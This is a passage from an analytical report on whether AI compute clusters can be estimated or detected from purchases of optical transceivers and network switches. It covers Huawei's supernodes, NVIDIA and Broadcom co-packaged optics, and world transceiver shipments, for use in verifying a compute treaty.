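| Multi-plane in two layers | 4 | 400,000 |
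| Two-layer islands, with copper to the leaf switches | 2.3 | 230,000 |
| TPU cubes, with no back-end network between groups | 1.5 | 150,000 |
| Separate 72-GPU racks, with no back-end network | 0 | 0 |

Vera Rubin racks with two 800G ports per GPU would double the number of 800G ends in every GPU design that has a back-end network.

A verifier who saw an order for 400,000 optical ends, without knowing the design, could not tell a four-layer cluster of 50,000 accelerators from a set of copper-cabled islands with about 175,000. Most of the designs that need fewer optics slow training only a little, so a builder who wants to make a cluster look smaller has many options. But a builder who wants 100,000 GPUs to train one model by the usual methods would still have to buy optics for hundreds of thousands of link ends. Only the design in the last row of the table needs no optics, and it would leave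 the builder with about 1,400 separate racks that could be used together only through low-communication training.

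## Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 and designs that need more optics

CloudMatrix 384, which Huawei introduced in 2025, has about 18 transceivers per accelerator, compared with six optical ends per accelerator in a conventional three-layer cluster. It joins 384 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips into one scale-up network. Huawei calls such a machine a supernode or SuperPoD. NVIDIA builds the same kind of network with copper links inside a single NVL72 rack, but Huawei's spans 16 racks and uses optical links.

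### Where the 6,912 transceivers go

Zuo, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe the layout in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*. Twelve racks hold 48 servers with eight accelerators each, and four racks hold switches. Each server also contains seven switch chips, which form the first layer of the scale-up network. The second layer has 112 switch chips in the four switch racks. Every first-layer chip has 16 links to the second layer, and the resulting 5,376 links give the accelerators full bandwidth to one another.

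Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) estimate in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* that the machine needs 6,912 400G transceivers, and that the scale-up network uses the vast majority of them, 14 per chip. For 384 chips, that makes 5,376, which is also the number of links in Huawei's description, so the two accounts agree if each module serves two links. The other 1,536 belong to the back-end network that connects one supernode to others, according to besthub.dev, a website that summarizes the same analysis. That is four per chip, as in any two-layer fat-tree. The two figures add up to 6,912, so the count leaves out the front-end network.

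The Tom's Hardware article *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* repeats the count but describes the modules as 800G. An analyst who relied on it would estimate the machine's network capacity at twice the real figure.

CloudMatrix 384 performs 300 petaflops (a petaflop is 10^15 operations per second) at 16-bit precision. TechRadar's *No Nvidia?* gives 180 petaflops for the NVL72. Huawei's machine therefore has about 1.7 times the computing power, but uses more than five times as many chips. Patel and colleagues estimate that it draws 4.1 times as much electrical power as the NVL72, and besthub.dev puts Huawei's at close to 500 kilowatts.

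### Why weaker chips lead to more optics

Each Ascend 910C provides about 0.78 petaflops, less than a third as much as each GPU in NVIDIA's NVL72. It takes about 230 of them to match one NVL72 rack. At 32 per rack, they fill more than seven racks, not counting the switches.

Copper cannot easily connect that many racks. Huawei puts the switch racks in the middle of the row. If each rack is 60 centimeters wide, like the company's newer cabinets, the racks at the ends are 3.6 meters from the nearest switch rack, and the cables also have to run up and down. NVIDIA's passive copper cables for its 800G generation reach 3 meters at most.

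In 2022 NVIDIA announced a similar machine that would have joined 256 H100s over optical links, but Patel and colleagues report that the company dropped the plan because the transceivers and the two layers of switches made the system too expensive and unreliable and used too much power. NVIDIA could return to copper because its next chips were powerful enough to make a single rack useful, but Huawei had no such chips. Patel and colleagues argue that China is short of advanced chips but has plenty of electricity, so Huawei can accept the extra power that optics use. Huawei's rotating chairman, Xu Zhijun, gave a similar explanation in Yicai Global's *Huawei Expands Global AI Push With Super-Node Launch at MWC 2026* (2026), saying that only supernodes and clusters could overcome the limits of Chinese chipmaking.

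Even with weak chips like Ascends, a builder could avoid an optical scale-up network by using ordinary eight-chip servers and a two-layer back-end network. This design would need four optical ends per chip, as with H100s. Models too large for one server would run more slowly, but a state hiding a cluster might accept that.

A builder could avoid optics by keeping Huawei's cabinets separate, but each would have relatively little computing power. Huawei sells its newer Atlas 950 in cabinets of 64 chips with 31 petaflops at 16-bit precision, about as much as 31 H100s. That is almost twice the computing threshold in MIRI's draft treaty, but NVIDIA's Vera Rubin rack is equivalent to about 290 H100s, so a builder would need about nine times as many Huawei cabinets for the same computing power.

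### Transceivers per petaflop

The table compares CloudMatrix 384 with NVIDIA clusters that have one 400-gigabit port per GPU. For each design, the last column shows how much computing power an analyst would infer from CloudMatrix's 6,912 transceivers by assuming they belonged to that design.

| Design | 400G ends per accelerator | Petaflops per accelerator | 400G ends per petaflop | Petaflops inferred from 6,912 transceivers |
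|---|---|---|---|---|
| CloudMatrix 384 | 18 | 0.78 | 23 | 300 (correct) |
| H100, three layers | 6 | 0.99 | 6.1 | 1,140 |
| H100, two layers | 4 | 0.99 | 4.0 | 1,710 |
| GB200 NVL72, three layers | 6 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 2,880 |
| GB200 NVL72, two layers | 4 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 4,320 |

An analyst who used an H100 ratio would overestimate the computing power by a factor of about four to six, and one who used a GB200 ratio by a factor of ten to fourteen. By comparison, the largest single error in the earlier estimates for NVIDIA clusters was a factor of two. Mistaking the modules for 800G would double the overestimates for Huawei's system.

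Most of the difference from the H100 comes from the optical scale-up network, since the chips are only about a fifth less powerful. Without that network, an Ascend cluster would have about five ends per petaflop, within the range for H100s. The verifier therefore has to know both that the builder uses Huawei chips and whether they are in supernodes.

A detailed order could show this. In an NVIDIA cluster, the switches have three or five ports for every port on a network card. In CloudMatrix, only one of the 18 transceivers per chip serves the chip's back-end port, so the others outnumber it 17 to 1. No ordinary two- or three-layer network would produce such a ratio. But the owner of a site probably buys a supernode as a finished product. Huawei would then be the one ordering the transceivers separately, and its order would not show where the machine was going.

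If a verifier can see the orders, the extra optics make a cluster of Huawei chips easier to notice. Twenty supernodes would draw about 10 megawatts, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect clusters below roughly that size to be much harder to detect by satellite. The twenty supernodes would have the computing power of about 6,000 H100s but need 138,000 transceivers of 400G. The same number of H100s in a three-layer network would need about 36,000 optical ends.

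### The Atlas 950 and 960

TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry's first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) reports that Huawei had deployed more than 1,000 supernodes of Ascend 910C chips by September 2026. If all of them were full-size, they would contain at least 384,000 chips and 6.9 million transceivers. The chips would have about as much computing power as 300,000 H100s, but an estimate based on the number of transceivers per H100 in a three-layer network would be 1.15 million H100s.

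Huawei's newer supernodes are much smaller than the ones it announced in September 2025. The table compares the original plan, as reported by Converge Digest, with what Huawei had delivered or announced a year later.

| | Plan in September 2025 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Atlas 950 | 8,192 chips, 8,000 petaflops at 8-bit precision, on sale in the fourth quarter of 2026 | Up to 1,024 chips and 1,000 petaflops, in commercial use |
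| Atlas 960 | 15,488 chips, 30,000 petaflops at 8-bit precision, on sale in the fourth quarter of 2027 | Up to 4,096 chips and 8,000 petaflops, with the first chips due in the first quarter of 2027 |

*华为发布新一代AI算力基础设施* (董 and 白, 2026) confirms the smaller sizes and reports that the Ascend 950 supernode was already in commercial use in September. Its early deployment is hard to trace. ServerNews reports in *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026) that the first cluster built on the 950DT, the version of the chip that Huawei lists for the Atlas 950, was a $150 million site for foreign customers that opened in mid-November. The systems in use in September may have contained the other version, the 950PR, which Epoch AI describes as a chip for processing prompts.

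A smaller supernode does not necessarily need fewer optics per chip. The 1,024-chip Atlas 950 still fills 16 compute cabinets, with optical links between them. Each of its chips has 6.7 terabits per second of scale-up bandwidth in each direction. The 910C has about 2.8, assuming half of the 14 scale-up transceivers per chip are at the chip's own end. The newer chip also has less computing power at 16-bit precision, 0.49 petaflops against 0.78, so its scale-up bandwidth per petaflop is almost four times as high. However, some of the traffic stays inside a cabinet, where copper can carry it.

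For the Atlas 960, Huawei has replaced the plug-in transceivers in the scale-up network with optical units mounted a few centimeters from the chips. *Huawei Unveils the Industry's First NPO Optical Engine with Built-in Light Source* (LiveNews.co.nz, 2026), a copy of the company's announcement, reports that this removed 48,000 transceivers of 800G each, while TechNode gives 40,000. *华为在2026全联接大会发布昇腾960超节点，采用NPO技术* (杨, 2026) reports that the machine has 5,500 of the new units at 7.2 terabits per second each. That is about the capacity of 48,000 of the transceivers, so the larger number fits better.

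With ordinary transceivers, the Atlas 960 would have needed almost 12 800G modules per chip for its scale-up network alone. If the chip is half as fast at 16-bit precision as at 8-bit, that is equivalent to 24 400G transceivers per petaflop, compared with 18 for CloudMatrix's scale-up network. Huawei's new chips are better, but its designs still need at least as much optical capacity for the same computing power. A verifier who counted only plug-in modules would now miss most of that capacity.

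Other Chinese companies are also building supernodes. According to China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026), almost every major computing vendor at a Shanghai conference in July showed one. A single "Huawei ratio" would be little safer than a single NVIDIA ratio, because each vendor can choose its own number of chips and mix of copper and optics.

### A serving machine full of optics

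Zuo and colleagues present CloudMatrix 384 mainly as a machine for serving models. They ran DeepSeek-R1 on 256 of its 384 chips. Six groups of 16 chips processed prompts, and one group of 160 generated answers. Each chip contains two processors, and each of the 320 processors in the large group held one expert, compared with three per GPU in DeepSeek's own service.

Each chip in the large group generated 1,943 tokens per second, while each user waited less than 50 milliseconds between tokens. The paper cites 2,172 tokens per second for an H100 and up to 2,325 for an H800. Per unit of computing power, the Ascend generated 10 to 17 percent more tokens than those two. In reading prompts, it measured more efficient than the H100 but slightly less efficient than the best H800 result. Huawei's engineers tested their own machine and took the other figures from published reports, so differences of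 this size are weak evidence that one design is better.

The network made a clearer difference to individual tasks. With the experts spread over 256 processors, returning their results took 149 microseconds on CloudMatrix and 360 on H800s. When the chips fetched caches saved from earlier requests, using the scale-up network instead of the ordinary data center network let them process prompts up to 1.52 times as fast.

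Dense optics are therefore useful for inference, though the H100 and H800 results show that a company can serve the same model efficiently with far fewer transceivers. A high transceiver count is poor evidence of training because about 78 percent of CloudMatrix's transceivers belong to the scale-up network, which carries heavy traffic in both training and inference. Huawei says it designed the machine for both, and *Huawei Connect 2026* (Li, 2026) reports the same of the Atlas 960. An analyst who found 18 transceivers per accelerator would have good reason to suspect a large supernode of relatively weak chips, but would know little about whether the owner used it for training or inference.

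The size of the network doesn't reveal the size of the jobs either. Zuo and colleagues used records of real workloads to simulate how customers would share supernodes. With jobs divided into blocks averaging about 10 chips, a 384-chip supernode kept more than 94 percent of its chips allocated, compared with less than 91 percent for a 224-chip one. A cloud company could want a larger supernode just because it leaves a smaller share of its chips idle.

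This leaves the back-end network, where training still needs much more bandwidth than inference, although larger supernodes reduce that need as well. In the earlier DeepSeek-R1 example, a 72-GPU group exchanged gradients with other groups at an average of 15 gigabits per second per GPU. If each training step still took 10 seconds, the average would be 2.8 gigabits per second per chip with 384 chips in the group, and less than 0.3 with 4,096.

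Zuo and colleagues propose merging the back-end network with the ordinary data center network. They expect the combined network to be enough for most AI work, including training, because the heaviest traffic stays inside each supernode. A training cluster built this way would have no separate back-end network for a verifier to find, and the traffic that best distinguishes training from inference would travel over the same equipment that connects the servers to storage and users.

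## Co-packaged and linear-drive optics

NVIDIA's switches with built-in optics and Huawei's optical units for the Atlas 960 replace plug-in transceivers. Some newer transceivers still plug in but lack the DSP, the signal-processing chip that most fast transceivers contain. A verifier who counts transceivers needs to know which parts of a cluster will still be sold separately.

### Inside a transceiver

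A switch chip sends data as an electrical signal to the front panel, where the transceiver plugs in. SemiAnalysis puts the distance at 15 to 30 centimeters. According to NVIDIA's *Scaling AI Factories with Co-Packaged Optics for Better Power Efficiency*, the signal can lose 22 decibels on the way, which leaves less than 1 percent of its power. The transceiver's DSP reconstructs the signal. A laser supplies light, and a modulator varies the light to carry the data down the fiber. At the other end, a photodetector turns the light back into an electrical signal, and another DSP cleans it up. Because data flows both ways, every transceiver contains all of these parts.

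The DSP uses a lot of power. In a 1.6T transceiver that draws about 30 watts, it accounts for more than half, according to NVIDIA's *A New Era in Data Center Networking*. Engineers have found three ways to reduce or remove the need for it:

- Linear-drive optics leave the clean-up to the switch or network card. The transceiver keeps its laser, modulator and photodetector, and still plugs into the front panel.
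- Near-packaged optics move the modulators and photodetectors into an "optical engine" on the circuit board, close to the switch chip, so the electrical signal has less distance to travel.
- Co-packaged optics put the engines in the same package as the chip. The signal travels less than half an inch and loses about 4 decibels, so 40 percent of its power arrives.

With co-packaged optics, the fibers plug directly into the switch. NVIDIA keeps the lasers outside the package, in replaceable units on the front panel, because lasers are the parts most likely to fail. Huawei's near-packaged engines have built-in lasers.

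### NVIDIA's and Broadcom's switches

NVIDIA sells the same 144-port InfiniBand switch with either plug-in modules or co-packaged optics. According to NVIDIA's manual, the Q3400 has 72 slots for plug-in modules, each serving two 800G ports, while the Q3450 has fiber connectors. The Q3450 contains 72 optical engines, one for each module they replace. NVIDIA's and Broadcom's Ethernet switches use larger engines, so they need fewer.

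| Switch | Capacity in 800G ports | Optical engines | Ports per engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Q3450 (InfiniBand) | 144 | 72 | 2 |
| NVIDIA SN6810 (Ethernet) | 128 | 32 | 4 |
| NVIDIA SN6800 (Ethernet) | 512 | 128 | 4 |
| Broadcom Bailly (Ethernet) | 64 | 8 | 8 |
| Broadcom Davisson (Ethernet) | 128 | 16 | 8 |

APNIC's *Co-Packaged Optics* (2025), an explainer by the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region, gives the engine count for Bailly, and Converge Digest gives the count for Davisson. A verifier who knew only the number of engines could misjudge network capacity by a factor of four.

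Laser units are a more consistent measure, at least for NVIDIA. The Q3450 has 18, the SN6810 has 16 and the SN6800 has 64, or one for every eight ports. NVIDIA puts eight lasers in each unit, and each laser supplies four data lanes. Plug-in modules typically have one laser per lane, so the new switches need a quarter as many lasers.

The makers claim large power savings. NVIDIA gives 5 watts per port for its Ethernet switches, compared with 25 for plug-in transceivers, and Broadcom claims a reduction of more than 70 percent in optics power. SemiAnalysis puts the energy saving at more than 50 percent and reports that many developers hope for 80. Part of the saving comes from the lasers, which use 2 watts per port instead of 10, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Commercializes Silicon Photonics with InfiniBand and Ethernet Switches* (2025). The saving for a whole switch is smaller because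 the switch chips still need power. In *Unbox one of NVIDIA's first co-packaged optics switches with us*, Lambda, a company that rents out GPUs, gives 3.95 kilowatts for the Q3450 and 7.0 for a standard switch, a reduction of 44 percent.

There is less evidence on reliability. NVIDIA advertises links 15 times as reliable as those with plug-in transceivers. Broadcom cites a million port-hours at Meta without a "link flap", in which a connection drops and recovers. A three-layer network for 100,000 accelerators has about 500,000 switch ports, so it would accumulate a million port-hours in only two hours.

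Lambda has since installed NVIDIA's switches at a campus in Quebec. Photonics Online's *Lambda Announces World's First Large-Scale CPO Deployment Of NVIDIA Photonics Switches*, a company announcement from November 2026, describes a cluster of more than 10,000 GPUs. In Lambda's tests, the co-packaged optics matched the throughput of plug-in ones, reduced delays by 4 to 10 percent, and ran at a median of 36°C instead of 51°C. Cooler parts usually last longer, but the announcement includes no failure rates.

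Other deployments were at an earlier stage. TrendForce's *NVIDIA and Broadcom Begin Volume Ramp of CPO Switches* (2026) reported in July that NVIDIA was shipping its Ethernet version to selected partners and Broadcom was shipping Bailly in limited numbers. NVIDIA names CoreWeave, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle among its first customers.

### How quickly plug-in modules will disappear

李 (2026), in *直击光博会*, reported from a September trade fair in Shenzhen that plug-in modules were still the main choice for links between racks, while near-packaged and co-packaged optics were advancing inside scale-up networks. TrendForce's *AI Infra Market Bulletin* (2026) had also identified scale-up networks as the main source of demand for the new optics.

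Later reports support the point about plug-in modules, but the new optics have made less progress inside scale-up networks than the trade fair suggested. The NVIDIA switches in Lambda's cluster connect racks to one another, and many products for scale-up networks are still in development. Semiconductor Today's *Six leading opto component makers bet on VCSEL near-packaged optics*, from October, forecasts that several near-packaged designs will go on sale in 2027 and 2028. In Data Center Frontier's *AI Clusters and the New Economics of Data Center Optics*, Cisco's Bill Gartner predicts that questions of repair and supply will take several years to settle before either form is common in scale-up networks.

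Forecasts of how quickly co-packaged optics will be adopted differ widely. In June 2026, SemiAnalysis cut its forecast for NVIDIA's co-packaged switches, according to 李's *回应SemiAnalysis？*. The same article reports that Morgan Stanley expected worldwide shipments of only 6 to 7 million optical engines in 2027, while the market expected 20 to 30 million. The bank blamed manufacturing problems, including assembly yields of only 20 to 50 percent. EconoTimes' *CPO and NPO Optical-Engine Shipments Projected at 62.9 Million in 2028*, published in December, reports a TrendForce forecast roughly ten times Morgan Stanley's figure for the previous year, so at least one of the two forecasts is probably far off.

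Even Morgan Stanley's figure of 6.5 million engines is large enough to matter to a verifier, since it would supply the switches for 2.6 million accelerators if every engine served two 800G ports in a three-layer network. The bank expects plug-in modules to remain on sale alongside these engines through 2028. James (2026), in *Near-packaged optics (NPO) gains ground as the industry hedges*, reports that analysts expect near-packaged optics to sell in volume until the end of the decade.

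### Counting parts in a 100,000-accelerator cluster

By the fat-tree formula, connecting 100,000 accelerators with one 800G port each at full bandwidth through three layers of 144-port switches takes about 3,500 switches, with 500,000 of their ports in use. The formula closely matches Lambda's plans, which list 1,440 co-packaged switches for 41,472 GPUs.

The table shows what a verifier could count in the back-end network with each kind of optics. The near-packaged column is hypothetical and assumes engines with no DSP and the same capacity as Huawei's (7.2 terabits per second). The co-packaged column uses the Q3450.

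| | Conventional | Linear-drive | Near-packaged | Co-packaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switches | 3,500 | 3,500 | 3,500 | 3,500 |
| Switch-side modules | 250,000 | 250,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Card-side modules | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| DSPs in modules | 350,000 | 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Optical engines | 0 | 0 | 56,000 | 250,000 |
| Separate laser units | 0 | 0 | 0 | 62,500 |

Linear-drive optics hardly affect the method because they don't change the number of modules. They would mislead only a verifier who tracked DSP sales. Co-packaged optics could also reduce sales of the remaining DSPs, since *Ethernet Switch with Co-Packaged Optics*, a product notice for Broadcom's Davisson switch, lists linear-drive modules among those that can connect to it.

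Co-packaging removes 71 percent of the transceiver modules, but none of those at the network cards. NVIDIA's product table pairs its co-packaged switches with network cards that still use plug-in modules. Lambda writes that co-packaging eliminates transceivers as a class of component, and gives a figure of 655,000 transceivers for a conventional cluster of 128,000 GPUs. That is about five per GPU, which matches the number of switch ports per GPU in a three-layer network, so the figure appears to leave out the transceivers at the network cards.

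Co-packaging can make a count of card-side optical modules more reliable. The Q3450 does not work with copper cables, so a builder who uses it for the leaf switches needs an optical module at every connected card port. A builder could still avoid these modules by using ordinary leaf switches with copper cables, and co-packaged switches only in the upper layers.

A verifier might underestimate the number of accelerators by applying the old ratio to the smaller module count. The conventional cluster has 3.5 modules per accelerator, counting both ends of each link. A verifier who saw 100,000 modules and divided by 3.5 would estimate fewer than 29,000 accelerators.

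Estimating the number of network layers also becomes harder. The verifier can no longer compare switch-side modules with card-side ones, and has to multiply the number of switches by the ports on each instead. A co-packaged switch contains all its engines whether or not the owner uses every port. In a layout like NVIDIA's GB200 design, which leaves many ports empty, counting engines would produce the same overestimate as counting switches.

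The number of switches can also fall sharply. The SN6800 combines four switch chips with internal fibers that spread connections among them, which NVIDIA says avoids extra layers of switches. It works much like the four-plane network described earlier, but in one box. Two layers of these switches could connect 100,000 accelerators with about 590 boxes, 75,000 engines and 37,500 laser units. Each box would account for about 170 accelerators, so a verifier who missed a dozen boxes would miss the equivalent of about 2,000 accelerators.

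Card-side modules may eventually disappear too. Photonics Online's *Lightmatter Delivers Open Rack CPO Switch And XPU Scale-Up Server* (2026) describes a demonstration in October of co-packaged optics in an accelerator tray as well as a switch. The design is for scale-up networks, but if builders adopted something similar for the back-end network, a verifier could count only finished machines and laser units.

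### Fewer products from fewer sellers

Plug-in transceivers are interchangeable, and several vendors sell them. A builder could divide an order for 250,000 modules evenly among ten sellers, so that each saw only a tenth of it. Co-packaged switches are harder to buy discreetly because few companies can make them. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Spectrum-X Ethernet Photonics Enters Full Production* names one manufacturer for each stage of NVIDIA's Ethernet switch, from the optical chips at TSMC to final assembly at Foxconn. TrendForce reports that only a small number of suppliers can mass-produce the optical engines.

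These suppliers would know how many parts they had made, but not necessarily where the finished switches went. NVIDIA and its resellers would know more about where they went. Lambda says NVIDIA's engineers helped with the racks, cooling and fibers at its first installation, and such help would make it harder for a builder to keep a site secret. Later customers may need less help, since NVIDIA advertises the switches as easier to install than conventional ones.

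Co-packaging clearly hurts a verifier who can see only trade in transceivers, but it probably helps one with access to the switch makers' sales records, because 3,500 switches from one company are easier to trace than 250,000 modules from several. This benefit requires the maker and its government to cooperate, so co-packaging would not help against a state that makes its own switches.

A builder can also keep using plug-in modules. NVIDIA's newest Ethernet chip works with either kind of optics, and Converge Digest lists co-packaging as optional for Broadcom's. By Lambda's figures, conventional switches would add about 10.6 megawatts to the power demand of a 100,000-GPU cluster, whose GPUs alone draw 140 megawatts. A state could supply the extra power, but it would then have to buy the 250,000 switch-side modules.

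## Other buyers of the same equipment and the size of the world market

An order for 250,000 switch-side modules would be a small share of the world market. 李 reports a Goldman Sachs forecast that manufacturers will ship about 78 million modules of 800G or faster in 2026, enough for about 300 such orders. A verifier trying to notice one such order would need to know who the other buyers are and how their orders differ.

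### How much of the market is AI

More than half of the money spent on data center switches now goes to AI networks. Dell'Oro Group, a market research firm, found that sales for AI back-end networks first exceeded those for front-end networks in the second quarter of 2026, when the back-end market was about three years old. Growth continued in the third quarter, according to the firm's *AI Back-End Ethernet Sales More Than Double in 3Q2026* (2026).

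Sales in dollars may exaggerate growth in the amount of equipment sold. Morgan (2026), in *As Goes AI Compute, So Goes Ethernet Networking*, puts sales of data center Ethernet switches at about $10 billion in the first quarter, 61 percent more than a year earlier. Morgan suspects that a good part of the increase came from higher component prices, especially for memory.

AI also dominates sales of fast transceivers. Lightwave's *AI applications to dominate the Ethernet transceivers market between 2026-2030* quotes the research firm LightCounting as writing that AI "has taken full control" of the Ethernet transceiver market. I-Connect007's *Google’s High-Speed Interconnect Architecture to Push 800G+ Optical Transceiver Share Past 60%* gives TrendForce's estimate that modules of 800G or faster will grow from 19.5 percent of world shipments in 2024 to over 60 percent in 2026.

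That percentage depends on what the researcher counts as a transceiver. Goldman Sachs counts 548 million modules of all speeds in 2026, so the fast ones make up only 14 percent of units, though they bring in two-thirds of the revenue. TrendForce's *Global AI Optical Transceiver Market to Reach US$26 Billion in 2026* (2026) puts the total at about 92 million.

An order for 800G modules therefore probably comes from someone building for AI. This helps a verifier rule out most buyers of network equipment, but most of the remaining buyers are companies with no reason to hide their AI clusters.

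### What the other buyers order

A module's type shows how far it can send data. SR modules reach up to about 100 meters, DR modules 500 meters, and FR modules 2 kilometers. Coherent modules encode data in the phase of the light as well as its brightness, which lets them reach 80 kilometers or more.

| Buyer | Typical fast modules | How the rest of the order differs from one for an AI back-end network |
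|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cloud | 100G to 800G, DR and FR | Fewer fast network cards, less bandwidth in the upper layers |
| Telecom and links between data centers | 400G and 800G coherent | Few or no network cards, equipment for long fiber routes |
| Scientific supercomputers | 200G to 800G, SR and DR, often for InfiniBand | Very little |
| Declared AI inference | 400G to 1.6T, SR and DR | Very little |

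**Ordinary cloud.** A short-reach module used to be a better sign of an AI cluster than it is now. NVIDIA moved its 800G links from SR to DR around mid-2024, according to Lightwave's *AI scale-up raises the stakes for transceivers and CPO adoption*. Cignal AI (2026), which tracks optical component shipments, reports that nearly all 1.6T modules are also DR. Cloud companies use DR modules in their ordinary networks too, so a verifier has to look at the rest of the order. An ordinary cloud network usually has slower server ports and more oversubscription than an AI back-end network.

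Amazon's AI training networks may become easy to tell apart from its other networks. IEEE ComSoc's *KT’s 800 Gbps “AI-Dedicated Lines” for AI Data-Center Interconnects* also describes a design that Amazon now uses in most of its new data centers. It replaces the layers of a fat-tree with a flat, partly random pattern of links, which passive boxes called ShuffleBoxes create by rearranging the fibers. The design needs 69 percent fewer switches and routers. Amazon's head of network engineering, Matt Rehder, said that it suits the company's main services but that AI training traffic is too coordinated for it. An order with thousands of ShuffleBoxes would therefore suggest that the equipment was not for training, but only if the buyer were Amazon or a company that had copied its design.

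Many cloud orders still differ from AI orders in speed. At Applied Optoelectronics, an American transceiver maker, 100G products brought in 38 percent of data center revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and 800G products only 12 percent, according to 卜 in *美国光模块龙头AAOI电话会*. The difference will shrink, because the largest cloud companies adopt each new speed first, mainly for AI, and the rest of the market follows once volumes are high, according to slides from Cisco (2026). AI services also increase traffic on the front-end network, the subject of Dell'Oro Group's *Agentic AI and Inference to Supercharge Front-End Networks Growth* (2026).

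Telecom networks and links between data centers use coherent modules, which are easy to exclude from a count of back-end equipment because links within a room don't need a module with an 80-kilometer range. The telecom market is also smaller, with optical component revenue of $2.0 billion in the first quarter of 2026, compared with $7.7 billion for components used in data centers.

However, AI companies now also buy coherent modules. Meta has begun installing 800G ones to connect its AI sites, and Cignal AI forecasts that the market for such links will reach $9.1 billion a year in 2030. ServerNews' *Dell'Oro Group* (2026) reports that sales of long-distance optical equipment grew 24 percent in the third quarter of 2026, while suppliers' revenue from the largest North American cloud companies grew 75 percent. A large order for coherent modules from an unknown company might suggest training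 spread over several sites, though companies also use such links to copy models and customers' data between sites.

A builder could rent a finished line from a telecom company instead of buying the optical modules itself. KT, a South Korean operator, rents out lines of 400 and 800 gigabits per second between AI data centers and designs the equipment for each customer. Verizon also offers lines that it runs itself, but its agreement to supply Google, worth more than $1 billion, is for "dark" fiber, which the customer connects to its own equipment. A builder who rented a line would not appear in the module makers' sales records, but the telecom company would know where both ends of the line are.

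Scientific supercomputers, which run simulations of weather or physics, resemble AI clusters most closely. They often have full bandwidth between all their processors, and many contain the same GPUs. Morgan notes that many scientific computing centers still prefer InfiniBand. These supercomputers cause few false alarms because they are rare and public agencies usually announce the large ones. Classified machines are the exception, and their owners would probably refuse to explain the purchase.

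InfiniBand was once a good way to distinguish AI clusters from the much larger number of Ethernet buyers. It had over 80 percent of the AI back-end market in late 2023, according to ISE Magazine's *Ethernet is Winning the War Against InfiniBand in AI Back-End Networks* (2025). By 2025, Ethernet made up more than two-thirds of sales, according to Dell'Oro Group's *Ethernet More Than Doubles Size of InfiniBand as the Leading Fabric* (2026). Ethernet's share was still about two-thirds in early 2026 despite a strong recovery in InfiniBand sales, according to Dell'Oro Group's *Ethernet Extends Lead in AI Scale-Out Networks Despite Strong InfiniBand Rebound* (2026).

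A verifier now learns little from an Ethernet order. If one in three AI builders chose InfiniBand and no other buyers did, an Ethernet order would lower the odds that the buyer was building for AI by only a third.

**Declared AI inference.** Companies that serve AI models are the hardest buyers to distinguish from companies that train them. Lightwave's *Ethernet broadens its lead in AI back-end networks* notes that back-end networks are used for both purposes, so market figures for these networks do not separate the two. Dell'Oro Group divides the networks' buyers into large American cloud companies, large Chinese ones, AI developers, "neoclouds" that rent out GPUs, and other large companies. Any of these may both train and serve models, so a buyer's category is weak evidence of how it uses the equipment.

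The small number of very large buyers helps a verifier. insideHPC's *AI Back-End Networks Continue Shift to Ethernet* (2025) names Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and xAI as the main sources of demand for back-end Ethernet. If these six companies declared their sites and purchases, a verifier could set aside much of the market and concentrate on the neoclouds, resellers and smaller companies. This would not help if one of the six were hiding the cluster, since an extra 250,000 modules would be a small part of its orders.

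### Shipments in 2025 and 2026

Estimates of world output differ by millions of modules. Cignal AI counted over 42 million modules of 400G or faster in 2025, split between 400G and 800G. An even split would mean about 21 million at 800G. Goldman Sachs expects shipments of modules of 800G or faster to grow 166 percent in 2026, which implies about 29 million in 2025. The two may define the market differently, but the 8 million modules between their figures would be enough for the switches in more than 30 clusters of 100,000 accelerators each.

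| | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|
| Cignal AI | About 21 million at 800G | More than 42 million at 800G, more than 10 million at 1.6T |
| Goldman Sachs | About 29 million at 800G or faster | 45 million at 800G, 33 million at 1.6T |
| TrendForce | | More than 55 million at 800G or faster |

(The TrendForce figure applies its 60 percent share to its total of 92 million.)

A hidden cluster's share of this output is small. The next table uses the earlier range of 1.5 to 2.5 switch-side modules per accelerator. Its output figures are the lowest and highest estimates for 2025 and 2026, and Goldman Sachs's forecast of 144 million modules for 2027.

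| Accelerators | Switch-side modules | Share of 2025 output | Share of 2026 output | Share of 2027 output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 15,000 to 25,000 | 0.05 to 0.12% | 0.02 to 0.05% | 0.01 to 0.02% |
| 100,000 | 150,000 to 250,000 | 0.5 to 1.2% | 0.2 to 0.5% | 0.1 to 0.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.5 to 2.5 million | 5 to 12% | 2 to 5% | 1 to 2% |

By Goldman Sachs's figure for 2026, the world's factories make 250,000 fast modules in a little over a day. A single network connecting a million accelerators might need a fourth layer of switches, and so more modules than the table lists, but it would still use less than 7 percent of 2026 output.

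The plans of one manufacturer, Applied Optoelectronics, give a rough check. In the summer of 2026, it had capacity for nearly 200,000 modules of 800G or 1.6T a month, and it planned to exceed 650,000 by the end of the year and 930,000 by the end of 2027. Making 250,000 modules would take about five and a half weeks at the summer rate and less than two weeks at the rate planned for the end of 2026. Actual output was much lower. The company's 800G sales in the second quarter were $12.8 million, which would be only 22,000 modules at Goldman Sachs's average price of about $580 for a fast module. The planned expansion depends on new factories, scarce components and customers' approval of the products.

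A cluster takes a larger share of the market when it uses the newest equipment. Shipments of 1.6T Ethernet switches passed one million ports in the third quarter of 2026, according to DIGITIMES's *全球AI後端乙太網路交換器3Q26銷售額倍增 1.6T出貨破百萬埠* (2026). A three-layer network that gives 100,000 accelerators 800 gigabits per second each needs the equivalent of 250,000 such ports. Building it with 1.6T switches would have taken about 25% of that quarter's shipments, but the builder could have avoided the attention such a large order would attract by choosing 800G switches.

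### Growth and forecasting errors

Shipment forecasts are often wrong by far more modules than a hidden cluster would use. In January 2026, Cignal AI expected more than 5 million 1.6T modules to ship that year. It raised its forecast to almost 10 million in April and to more than 10 million in June. The bank's September forecast was 33 million.

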